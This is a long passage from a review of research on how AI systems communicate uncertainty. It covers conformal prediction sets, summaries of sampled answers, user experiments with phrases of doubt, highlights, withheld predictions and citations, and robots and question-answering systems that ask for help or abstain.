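The low scores for certainty partly reflect the test. Even the most scattered estimates had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points, so a model may have been reasonable never to choose "completely uncertain", but it lost marks for not using the phrase. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also ranked the cases by a parameter k, the number of observations the estimate would be based on, but the spread also depends on the estimate itself. Estimates near 5% with k = 150 vary less than estimates near 45% with k = 550, although the test treats them as less certain. When the researchers ranked cases by variance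 instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. That is still well below its score for likelihood, so the difference between the two tasks is probably real.

The study shows that a 2026 model can turn a given probability into suitable words. The probabilities came from a simulation, so the study doesn't show that the model can estimate them itself. Band and colleagues tested a model's own confidence, but that model was three years older. Patients can't tell from either result whether to believe a current assistant that says it is 80% sure.

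### What stated confidence adds to a list

A text that gives several answers with percentages contains more information than a set does. The two skin patients with the set {psoriasis, melanoma} needed different actions, and a doctor could tell them apart if the text gave melanoma a 15% probability for one and 25% for the other. Band and colleagues build on a 2021 proof by Zhao and others that calibrated forecasts let a reader estimate the average loss from each way of deciding. Someone who maximises expected utility needs this estimate.

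Unlike a prediction set, a written percentage has no coverage guarantee, because it has no built-in correction for poor probabilities. Band and colleagues' reward is highest when the forecasts match the true probabilities, but training may not achieve that match, and the match may not hold for new kinds of question. A company could check past answers and replace "90%" with the 75% accuracy it observed, but that would correct only the average, and the figure for an individual patient could still be wrong.

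### Summaries of possible answers

A summary of possible answers includes the alternatives that a single score leaves out. In an example from Kirchhof and colleagues, a model asked for the main city of France could answer that it is 75% sure of Paris but that the answer could also be Toulouse or Marseille. That one sentence describes the whole spread of the model's answers, including how likely each one is.

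To find out whether a summary does this faithfully, they developed a metric called SelfReflect, which is based on a fill-in-the-blank test:

1. Sample 50 answers to a question, and obtain the summary to be tested.
2. Sample a further answer and hide one of its words.
3. Have a second model, the judge, predict the hidden word after reading the 50 answers.
4. Have the judge predict it again after reading only the summary.
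5. Measure the distance between the two sets of predicted probabilities, and average it over many words, answers and questions.

If the summary contains everything in the 50 answers that helps predict the next one, the predictions match and the distance is zero. Qwen3-8B answered the museum question with Antwerp 72% of the time and Madrid 28%. A judge that reads only "It is in Antwerp" will give Antwerp nearly all the probability for the blank, while one that reads the 50 answers will also give Madrid a substantial probability. Adding "but it could be Madrid" to the summary brings the predictions closer together.

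Kirchhof and colleagues tested the metric on 1,000 questions for which they had summaries of known quality. It ranked good summaries above ones with altered facts in 99.8% of cases. It ranked them above almost-good summaries, which were accurate but left out some possibilities and details, in 94.2% of cases. A language model asked to rate the same summaries ranked the good one above the almost-good one only 47.9% of the time, no better than chance.

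The metric was less sensitive to relative likelihood, ranking "most likely A, but it could also be B" above a plain "A or B" in 74.4% of cases. In a separate test on 200 questions, its rankings agreed with the majority of five human raters almost as well as individual raters agreed with one another.

### Describing the spread without sampling

It would be cheaper if a model could describe its possible answers without sampling them first. Kirchhof and colleagues compared a single ordinary answer with two kinds of summary. In one, they prompted the model to summarise all the possibilities in one go. In the other, they sampled 20 answers and had the same model summarise them. These are some of the distances, multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better:

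| Model | Ordinary answer | Prompted summary | Sample, then summarise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 96 | 105 | 90 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B (reasoning) | 96 | 108 | 90 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 103 | 104 | 89 |

The prompted summaries were worse than a plain answer for every model in the table, including the reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Summaries were better when the model sampled answers first, and on one set of questions they scored about as well as summaries that people wrote from the same kind of samples.

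The prompted summaries often overstated the model's uncertainty. For 36% of all the questions, Qwen2.5 72B's samples agreed on one answer, but the summary it wrote after reasoning about the possibilities mentioned several. Ordinary answers made the opposite error, giving a single option for the 46% of questions on which the samples differed. A model's description of its own uncertainty can therefore mislead even when it sounds careful, because it may list answers that the model would almost never give.

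The improvement from sampling is hard to judge in practical terms. Kirchhof and colleagues say the distances have no direct meaning without a baseline, and a drop from 91 to 84 doesn't show how much better informed a reader would be. The metric also ignores length, so a text that pasted all 50 answers together would probably score very well. The sampled summaries in the main comparison averaged 219 characters, about twice the length of an ordinary answer, and took about three times as long to produce.

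### Faithful to the model, not to the facts

A summary is easier to read than ten full answers and, unlike a set, can show which alternatives are more likely. But SelfReflect compares the summary only with the model's own answers. For the museum question, "probably Antwerp, perhaps Madrid" would be a faithful summary, even though the museum is in Amsterdam.

Kirchhof and colleagues also checked whether summaries included the reference answer. On Natural Questions, a language model judged that 76.0% of the summaries made from samples did, compared with 71.3% of ordinary answers. The other 24% of summaries would mislead a reader who assumed that a summary must contain the right answer.

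That 76.0% is a measured rate, which the method does not control. A summary that adds nothing to the samples also has the same upper limit as a set built from them. A single sentence can have a guarantee, as Jiang and colleagues' vaguer statements do, but SelfReflect has no calibration step to provide one.

### What the benchmarks leave untested

None of these studies compared a score, a written percentage, a summary and a prediction set on the same questions with the same number of samples. For the museum question, a reader could see an entropy of 0.59, "72% sure", a sentence about Antwerp and Madrid, or the set {Antwerp, Madrid}. The benchmarks don't show which of these would most often prompt someone to look the museum up. Only experiments with people can show whether readers interpret them correctly.

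The test questions also cover a narrow range. The teams led by Farquhar, Nikitin, Band and Kirchhof all used TriviaQA, where an answer is usually a name, and even the long paragraphs in the tests by Band and colleagues were mostly about trivia. Nikitin and colleagues say that their method still needs testing on code. A summary of ten possible programs would have to explain how their behavior differs, and the masked-word test may not detect whether the summary does so.

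Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages that came with some questions because the models made too few errors when given them. But many assistants now search for sources before they answer. Ten sampled answers might then agree because they all used the same mistaken page, or differ because each used a different page. An entropy score would reflect the search results as much as the model's knowledge.

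AUROC and calibration error count all mistakes equally. A score could separate wrong answers from right ones well on average and still miss the few mistakes that matter most, such as a confident and consistent answer that a melanoma is harmless.

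## Experiments in which people see other signs of uncertainty

Most people who use a language model see text rather than a prediction set or an entropy score. The text may contain a phrase of doubt, a highlighted passage or a list of sources, and sometimes people see a notice that the system has declined to answer. Researchers have tested how people respond to each of these signs. In most of the experiments, they assigned the displays at random, so differences between groups reflect the displays, but the tasks and measures vary much more than in the labelling experiments.

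### Phrases of doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and could use any source, including a web search. Three of the four groups also saw responses from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers adapted from Microsoft Copilot's output. The engine was right on four of the eight questions. One of these groups saw plain answers. For the other two, a random half of the answers opened with doubt, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but...").

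| Display | Same answer as the engine | Correct answers | Confidence in the engine's answers (1 to 5) | Willingness to use the engine (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No engine | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |

Answers that expressed doubt in the first person differed significantly from plain answers on all four measures, while answers that expressed it impersonally didn't differ significantly from plain answers on any. But the two wordings differed significantly from each other only in how willing people were to use the engine. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that first-person wording leads people to more correct answers than impersonal wording.

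The researchers had placed the phrases at random, so people couldn't use them to tell right answers from wrong ones. The phrases could help only by making people rely less on an engine that was wrong half the time. People without the engine did best, and they reported searching the web themselves 93% of the time, compared with 19% for people who saw the engine's answers without the phrases.

In an exploratory analysis, random impersonal doubt raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the engine was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the engine was right. Random first-person doubt raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% on wrong answers and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% on right ones. If these estimates held for a better engine, random impersonal doubt would lower overall accuracy once the engine was right more than about 57% of the time, and random first-person doubt would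 do so above about 74%. The estimates are too rough to set exact thresholds, but a good system still needs to express doubt more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

The wording also affected what people thought caused the uncertainty. In the impersonal group, 51.5% attributed it to conflicting or unreliable information or to a hard question, compared with 41.3% in the first-person group. Only 7.4% of the impersonal group attributed it to the system's limitations, compared with 20.7% of the first-person group. Wording might therefore help convey whether uncertainty comes from the question or the model, if the software can identify the source.

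### Wording and length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people on Prolific to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. Each person judged 40 answers that GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o gave to multiple-choice or trivia questions. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they computed from its token probabilities and did not show to participants.

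In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. Between a right answer and a wrong one, the models' own confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. The readers' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% or 60% of the time, not far above chance. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information about errors that was in the models' probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the answers too much.

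In the second experiment, the other 179 people saw answers that varied in stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and in length. The shortest version gave only the answer and the level of confidence, in about nine words. Short explanations typically had 24 to 34 words and long ones 64 to 115. Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident, as intended, but also when the text was longer. The longer explanations made readers no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

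Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They reused their existing data, keeping only the responses in which a participant had happened to see suitable wording, such as "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low. In these responses, participants' estimates were better calibrated than with ordinary explanations and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But the participants had never used a system whose wording was reliable, so they had no chance to learn how much weight to give it.

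Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's estimates, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

The type of question probably explains much of the contrast with the medical experiment. On a yes-or-no question, people who reject a wrong answer are left with the right one. These participants still had to choose among B, C and D after rejecting option A, and they mostly lacked the knowledge to do so. "I am not sure" gives them a reason to doubt the answer but no alternative, whereas a prediction set at least narrows the choice.

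### Highlighted code

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing which parts of computer code to highlight for checking. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each did three Python tasks, with up to ten minutes for each. They started each task with a program that contained errors, written by Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on tokens that Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that a programmer would probably need to change.

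The researchers had nine other programmers correct the same programs, six per task, to find the tokens that needed changing, and then highlighted every token that at least four of the six had edited. The two methods highlighted almost the same total number of characters, 205 and 203.

| Highlights | Minutes per task | Unit tests passed | Highlighted tokens changed | Other tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
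| None | 9.28 | 38.3% | – | 20.7% |
| Improbable tokens | 9.58 | 30.0% | 26.1% | 19.1% |
| Tokens likely to need editing | 8.61 | 50.0% | 64.7% | 12.9% |

Programmers were significantly faster when the highlights marked tokens likely to need editing than when they marked improbable tokens. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was only marginally significant. The differences in tests passed were not significant, although a study of 30 people could easily miss a real difference.

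Low probability was a poor guide to errors because there are often many good ways to write the same code. A programmer can give a new variable any of a dozen names, so each may be improbable without being wrong. The same problem arose with the cities on the Danube. In a task about converting numbers to base 7, the low-probability highlights marked correct words such as "class" and "return". The other method highlighted only a stray "0" that the program added to every result.

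The better highlights came from people who had already corrected these exact programs. The experiment therefore shows how useful accurate highlights could be, but not whether software can produce them for new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a general version could learn from records of programmers' edits.

Accurate highlights also carry a risk. Programmers changed fewer unmarked tokens with them than with no highlights, which suggests that they treated unmarked code as safe. That saves time if the highlights catch every error. But in the base 7 task, deleting the stray "0" made the program pass all the tests even though it still failed on one unusual input they didn't include.

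### Withheld predictions

Researchers often evaluate abstention in simulations, which assume that when the software abstains, people decide as they would have without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a pre-registered study of 259 clinicians from nine US states.

Each clinician read nine cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) can each cause this condition, alone or together, so the clinicians had to judge three possible diagnoses and choose treatments. They did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, one group saw a model's score for every diagnosis. The other group saw most of the scores, but in place of 28 of the model's 135 predictions there was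 a notice that the model "defers to you". About 90% of those 28 predictions were wrong. The table covers only decisions about these 28:

| Measure | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatment, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |
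| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses, among patients with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to about the level without AI. Missed treatment remained significantly more common than without AI, but only slightly more common than when clinicians saw the predictions, so there is little sign that withholding them added to these errors. The rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% was not significant. Diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, recovered almost completely.

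If a patient has heart failure, a wrong prediction rates heart failure as unlikely. Clinicians who saw the notice missed the treatment about as often as those who saw a wrong prediction. Everyone shown the notice had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean "unlikely". Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read it that way, or that the scores for the other diagnoses drew their attention. If the second explanation is right, claim-level filtering could also draw attention to the claims it leaves in.

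Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference from that baseline. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. With a real uncertainty score, clinicians would see more wrong predictions and fewer correct ones.

Experience with decision-support software may reduce the problem. Among clinicians who had never used such software, missed treatment was 13 percentage points higher than in the cases without AI, compared with 2 points higher among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so their experience with the software may not explain the difference.

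### Cited sources

Readers can treat a cited source as a sign that an answer is reliable, even though it doesn't state how confident the model is. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their experiment, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering alone, they saw the answer of an AI system that searches guidelines and a textbook, and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported the system's answer, then kept or changed their own.

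The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Those 23 cases, about 3% of the 736 decisions, count as counterfactual harm in the sense used for the labelling experiments.

Whether they followed the system depended strongly on how they rated the sources:

| Situation | At least one source rated as supporting the answer | No source rated as supporting it |
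|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Relying on the sources was reasonable on average, since the system was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 66% of the others. But wrong answers also seemed to have support in 23 cases, and in 15 of these the physician gave up a correct answer. Chanda and colleagues note that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that would make the answer correct.

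It isn't clear that the sources caused these changes of mind, because the researchers didn't vary them. A physician who already found the system's answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously. There was also no group without sources, and the physicians might have corrected some answers just by reconsidering the question. The figures on resisting wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust. That suggests sources can affect readers regardless of their content, but the study relied on non-experts' reports and didn't measure physicians' decisions.

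### Comparison with the labelling experiments

Unlike conformal sets, most of these signs either had no calibrated link to the system's errors or had a link that the researchers built in by hand. People also had different options once they doubted an answer.

| Sign | Link to the system's actual errors | What people could fall back on |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases of doubt | None, since the researchers placed them at random | A web search |
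| Wording and length | None at first; wording matched to the model's confidence afterwards, by selecting responses | Little knowledge of their own |
| Highlighted code | Strong for tokens that others had edited, weak for improbable tokens | Running and testing the code |
| Withheld predictions | Close to perfect, since the researchers used the known diagnoses | Medical training and the patient's record |
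| Cited sources | Substantial but imperfect | Medical training |

People given a conformal set nearly always chose a label from it, and people given a single answer usually accepted it. In both kinds of experiment, the display therefore helped when it contained the right answer and often did harm when it did not. People also seem to pay less attention to whatever the display omits or leaves unmarked. The programmers left unmarked code alone, and some clinicians seem to have discounted the diagnoses for which they saw no score.

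A longer prediction set signals more doubt, but a longer explanation makes readers more confident. In a written summary of possible answers, each alternative mentioned should lower the reader's confidence, while the extra words may raise it. This could matter for the sampled summaries that Kirchhof and colleagues tested, which were longer than ordinary answers.

The experiments also measured different things. The labelling experiments mainly counted correct labels. Counting correct answers would have missed that readers made better estimates when wording matched the model's confidence, because their answers didn't improve. It would also have missed that clinicians' errors shifted from unneeded treatment towards missed treatment. Measuring only trust or only accuracy can therefore give a misleading picture of how a display affects people.

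### Comparing two displays directly

None of these experiments showed people several generated answers side by side, or compared such a set with a phrase expressing doubt or a highlight on the same questions. Vasconcelos and colleagues review interviews by Sun and others in which programmers wanted to see alternative code where a model was uncertain. The interviews don't show whether programmers would choose the right alternative.

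Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, compared two ways of displaying a classifier's uncertainty: a score alone and a score broken down by the patient's characteristics. They report that the breakdown made medical experts more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones. In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer with an uncertainty of 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist commented that the doctor would need to know how much the patient smoked. The score alone would not have pointed to that question. However, the result concerns confidence in a fixed set of predictions, and the uncertainty in a paragraph of text cannot be divided so neatly among a list of input characteristics.

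### Lay participants and short tasks

The studies of phrases of doubt and explanations tested members of the public on questions outside their expertise. The finding that doubt improved readers' estimates but not their answers may not apply to specialists, who may know what else to consider when they read "I'm not sure". The two medical studies recruited professionals, but they used written cases in surveys of about 20 to 30 minutes, with no real patient at risk. Participants in the search experiment also did not ask about their own symptoms.

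None of the experiments lasted long enough to show how people respond when they see the same signs of uncertainty every day. First-person expressions of doubt made people less willing to use the search engine after only eight questions. Outside an experiment, people could switch to a product that sounds more confident, and would then lose the gain in accuracy.

Most of the systems also made far more errors than a useful product would. The search engine was wrong on half the questions, and every Codex program needed correction, so checking a doubtful answer would often reveal an error. If a system is wrong once in a hundred answers, people may check many highlighted passages without finding an error and stop checking.

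Every task also had an answer that the researchers could check, such as yes or no, a letter, a test result or a known diagnosis. No participant had to decide what to do after reading a long report that mixed right and wrong claims.

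## Trials of systems that ask, abstain or hand over

When a system expresses doubt in words or highlights a passage, the reader must decide what to do about it. A system can also act on its own uncertainty by asking a question, declining to answer or passing the decision to a person. Trials of such systems measure how often they complete a task, make an error or need help.

### Robots that ask for help

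Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system that decides whether to act or ask:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene, the instruction and a few examples. It writes four different next steps, labelled A to D.
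2. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
3. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probabilities for the five letters serve as scores.
4. Conformal prediction keeps every option whose probability reaches a calibrated cut-off.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose. The person stops the robot if none of them is right.

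The multiple-choice format turns an open question into a choice among five labels. It also makes the scores comparable, because each option is a single letter, whereas the probability of a sentence depends on its length.

Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30, and the other three options 0.15 between them. With a cut-off of 0.20, the prediction set contains both bowls, so the robot asks which one to use. If the instruction had named the plastic bowl and the model had given that option 0.93, the robot would have acted without asking.

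If the person always answers correctly and the robot can carry out every step, the task fails only when the set omits the right option. Coverage of 85% therefore gives a success rate of at least 85%. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration scenarios and added a safety margin, so that 99% of such calibration sets would meet the target. By a rough calculation, this margin means calibrating for about 89% coverage to guarantee 85%.

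In simulated trials with blocks and bowls, the instructions were vague about objects, numbers or positions, as in "a few blocks". Conformal sets came closest overall to the 85% target. The main comparison method, which was not calibrated, added options from most to least probable until their combined probability reached a chosen level. At some success rates, using conformal sets required up to 24% less human help than using this method.

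The researchers also tested real robots. One robot arm sorted three toy foods per trial according to a person's preferences, with a target of 75% and 50 trials per method. Another robot handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. For a fair comparison, the researchers tuned the uncalibrated method in simulation to choose the right plan as often as the conformal one.

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Average set size | Steps with a request for help |
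|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, conformal sets | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% |
| Sorting, uncalibrated sets | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | – | 0% |
| Kitchen, conformal sets | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Kitchen, uncalibrated sets | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |

Asking for help greatly improved success on both tasks, but it took a lot of human time. The sorting robot asked at least one question in 92% of trials. In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, below the 85% target. The guarantee assumes that the text describes the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step, so it doesn't cover physical errors such as dropping a bowl.

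With a weaker model, the system asked for help more often but didn't make more wrong plans. When the researchers replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E regardless of what they contained, the system still had the right plan 87% of the time. However, it asked for help in 86% of cases, up from 67% with PaLM 2. The researchers didn't run GPT-3.5 on the physical robot. *LBAP* (2024), which presents a later method that also considers whether an action is feasible, describes the original system as a basic baseline.

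### When the right step is not on the list

The model writes options A to D, so the right step may not be among them. If it isn't, option E counts as the right answer, both in calibration and in use. E serves the same purpose as the "everything else" label for sampled answers. The person can tell the robot what to do if the set includes E, but otherwise the robot either carries out a wrong step or offers the person only wrong ones.

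Option E therefore preserves the success rate by giving the person more work. A person can choose between two bowls quickly, but to supply a missing step they have to work out what the robot should do. Each counts as one request in the help rate. Four options may cover most of what a robot can sensibly do with three toy foods, but they would cover very little of what a model could write in a report, so option E would be needed far more often. The model would also have to detect when its own list was incomplete, and benchmark tests have found that missing answers are hard to detect.

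### Abstaining with a limit on errors

A system that answers factual questions may have nobody to ask when it is uncertain. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can say "I don't know" instead. The model gives a main answer and samples ten more, then estimates how many of the ten match the main one. The system abstains if this estimate is below a cut-off.

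Straitouri and colleagues used conformal risk control to cap counterfactual harm. The method sets the lowest cut-off that keeps the rate of wrong answers within a chosen limit, and abstentions don't count as wrong. If the limit is 5% and there are fewer than 19 calibration questions, the system has to abstain every time.

The researchers tested Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023, on TriviaQA and on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when events could have happened. They compared the number of matches with a simpler score, the probability the model gave to its main answer. The table shows the results with the largest calibration sets. Its last column can be calculated from the two before it.

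| Questions and error limit | Score | Unanswered | Wrong, among all questions | Wrong, among answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Matches | 11.7% | 8.2% | 9% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Probability | 21.9% | 8.4% | 11% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Matches | 33.1% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Probability | 61.4% | 3.8% | 10% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Matches | 65.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
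| TriviaQA, 10% | Probability | 54.4% | 6.2% | 14% |

The limit applies to all questions, including those the system doesn't answer. On TriviaQA, the system met its 10% limit even though about one in five of its answers was wrong. A user who sees an answer and has heard of the 10% limit would probably expect only one in ten to be wrong.

Abstention also withholds many right answers. When the system answered almost every Temporal Sequences question, it was wrong about 12% of the time. Meeting the 5% limit lowered that to 3.5% but left 33% of questions unanswered, so roughly three quarters of the withheld answers would have been right.

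The table gives the expected number of matches, which can be a fraction. A simple count of matches, from 0 to 10, did worse on TriviaQA, where the system abstained on every question. This was probably because all ten samples agreed with a wrong answer too often, so even the strictest cut-off left too many errors.

For Temporal Sequences, the researchers checked 100 of the marking program's decisions by hand and found four mistakes. They calculated that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points above the measured one, a margin as large as the stricter limit.

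Clinicians missed more treatments when they saw that a model had withheld a prediction than when they worked without AI. Abstentions can therefore do harm, although counting them all as harmless makes the mathematics simple.

### Choosing which failure to limit

"The set contains the right answer" is only one condition that a system might need to meet. Conf-Gen, the framework from Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, lets the user choose another. An admissibility function A gives each output a score, and a setting λ controls how cautious the system is. Calibration finds the lowest λ for which the guarantee holds:

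average of A(λ) over new cases ≥ γ,

where γ is the user's target. To achieve this, the average on n calibration cases must reach γ(n + 1)/n. With 99 cases and a target of 0.9, that means 90 successes, the same as in ordinary conformal prediction. But A can also be a fraction, and it can come from human ratings when no reference answer exists. Earlier risk control required that more caution never make any output worse. Conf-Gen requires this only on average.

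With the same model on TriviaQA, Conf-Gen produced shorter lists of answers than Quach and colleagues' method for most targets. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues attribute this to Conf-Gen calibrating only one setting, while the other method calibrates several on separate parts of the data.

Conf-Gen was also tested on clarifying questions, using the ClariQ dataset. A language model rates how ambiguous a request is, and the chatbot keeps asking for clarification until the rating is low enough. A conversation counts as a success if the request is unambiguous when the chatbot finally answers. Success rates on test data closely followed the guarantee. Higher targets required more questions, but the chatbot didn't just ask as many as it could. The guarantee covers only whether the chatbot asked enough, so a conversation can count as a success even if the final answer is wrong.

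In another test, an AI agent succeeded on about 60% of single attempts at web tasks such as finding a paper or booking a hotel. Conf-Gen collected independent attempts at each task until a language model rated one as complete enough. It guaranteed a minimum share of tasks on which at least one collected attempt would succeed. That share was above 65% with fewer than two attempts on average, and nearly 80% with more.

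If the agent had a 60% chance of success on each attempt at every task, two attempts would already be enough to complete 84% of tasks. The lower figure suggests that the agent kept failing on the same tasks, much as models keep getting the same factual questions wrong. Another language model judged whether the agent had succeeded, so that model's mistakes also affect the guarantee.

A list of attempts is also less useful for actions than for answers. Someone who wants one hotel room doesn't want three bookings, even if at least one is correct. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suggest running the attempts in a simulated environment and letting the user choose which plan to carry out. The user would then have the same difficulty choosing as with other prediction sets.

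The test on copied images scored each image by the share of ten human raters who judged that it did not reproduce a training image. An unrelated image also passed, so a generator could meet the target by ignoring the prompt. The researchers therefore reported separately how often raters found images unrelated to the prompt. Many of the images that passed were related to it, so the guarantee didn't depend on useless outputs.

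### Questions as a response to ambiguity

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents need richer ways to handle uncertainty than a single number, or separate numbers for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. (Kirchhof also led the team behind SelfReflect.) They point out that researchers define these two kinds in conflicting ways. For example, suppose a model has ruled out every possibility except that an event is certain to happen or that it is certain not to. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to zero if it means how many remain.

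The distinction is even less clear in a conversation, because a follow-up question can remove ambiguity. When someone asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, the answer depends on the country. A better-trained model would still need to ask, because only the user knows which country they mean.

Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the best model tested, a version of GPT-3.5, recognised ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Human annotators found only 53% of the follow-up questions helpful. The model is old, but it is still difficult to decide when to ask, partly because the user may not know the missing detail. A system that asks too much loses the user's interest, while one that never asks must either cover every possibility in a long answer or silently assume one.

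When uncertainty remains after the questions, they recommend summarizing the possible answers, explaining why the model can't narrow them to one, and suggesting what would help. They describe this as an extension of conformal sets.

The paper also presents objections to its own position. The authors agree that the two traditional terms remain useful and consider cases where a probability serves better than a written explanation. They also discuss whether asking follow-up questions is just another case of next-token prediction, and so needs no new research field.

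The trials support a compromise in which the system communicates through questions but uses a score to decide when to ask them. Ren and colleagues' robot and the ClariQ chatbot both compare that score with a calibrated cut-off. Asking questions changes what the user sees, but the system still needs a good score.

### Tasks with many steps

An agent's own mistakes can make later steps unlike the calibration cases. If a program that books travel enters the wrong date at step two, every later page shows flights for the wrong day. A cut-off calibrated on correct bookings has no guarantee on those pages. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) makes the related point that repeated loops can amplify an early error and make it harder for people to detect.

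Errors also accumulate over the steps of a task. If each of three steps had 75% coverage and misses were independent, all three sets would contain the right step only 42% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks. They score each calibration task by the lowest probability the model assigned to any of its correct steps, so a task with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 scores 0.4. They then set a cut-off low enough for the required share of tasks to score at or above it, and the robot uses that cut-off at every step.

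The calibration tasks contain only correct steps, so they don't represent what happens after a mistake. The proof still holds because a task with a mistake already counts as a failure. The guarantee limits how often tasks go wrong but can't cover the damage the robot does after a mistake.

When a step has several acceptable options, the guarantee also depends on the person picking the one the model ranks highest, because the system was calibrated on that choice. If both a Coke and a Sprite would do, the person must pick whichever ranks higher. The software lists the options in rank order and asks the person to choose the first acceptable one.

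Longer tasks require more human effort. For 90% success over 100 steps, each step would need coverage of about 99.9% if misses are independent, so the sets would grow and the agent would ask for help more often. People also have to label complete tasks for calibration, which took about four hours for 400 of the short robot tasks and would take much longer for tasks that fill a working day.

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues that most research still focuses on single questions, although agents now handle far more complex tasks. The obstacles it identifies include the difficulty of modelling how uncertainty changes during an interaction and a lack of fine-grained benchmarks. If a benchmark records only whether the whole task succeeded, researchers can't check whether an agent's uncertainty rose at the step that caused the failure.

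Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe a method, published by Feng and others in 2026, that examines individual steps. After a task fails, the method selects a run of consecutive steps, calibrated to contain the agent's first mistake in a chosen proportion of cases. The software can then return the agent to that part of the task. This helps with a draft or a program, but it can't undo a payment, and someone must first notice that the task failed.

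### The person who answers

Ren and colleagues assumed that people would always help correctly. In the sorting trials, they simulated a person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts. The kitchen robot asked for help in 67% of cases. If people had answered one in ten of those questions incorrectly, the share of correct plans could have fallen by almost seven percentage points.

People may answer some questions more reliably than others. Someone who asked for "the bowl" knows which one they meant, an advantage over participants who had to identify a blurred photo. But the same person may not know whether that bowl is microwave-safe. A success rate that combines both kinds of question doesn't show where human help is reliable.

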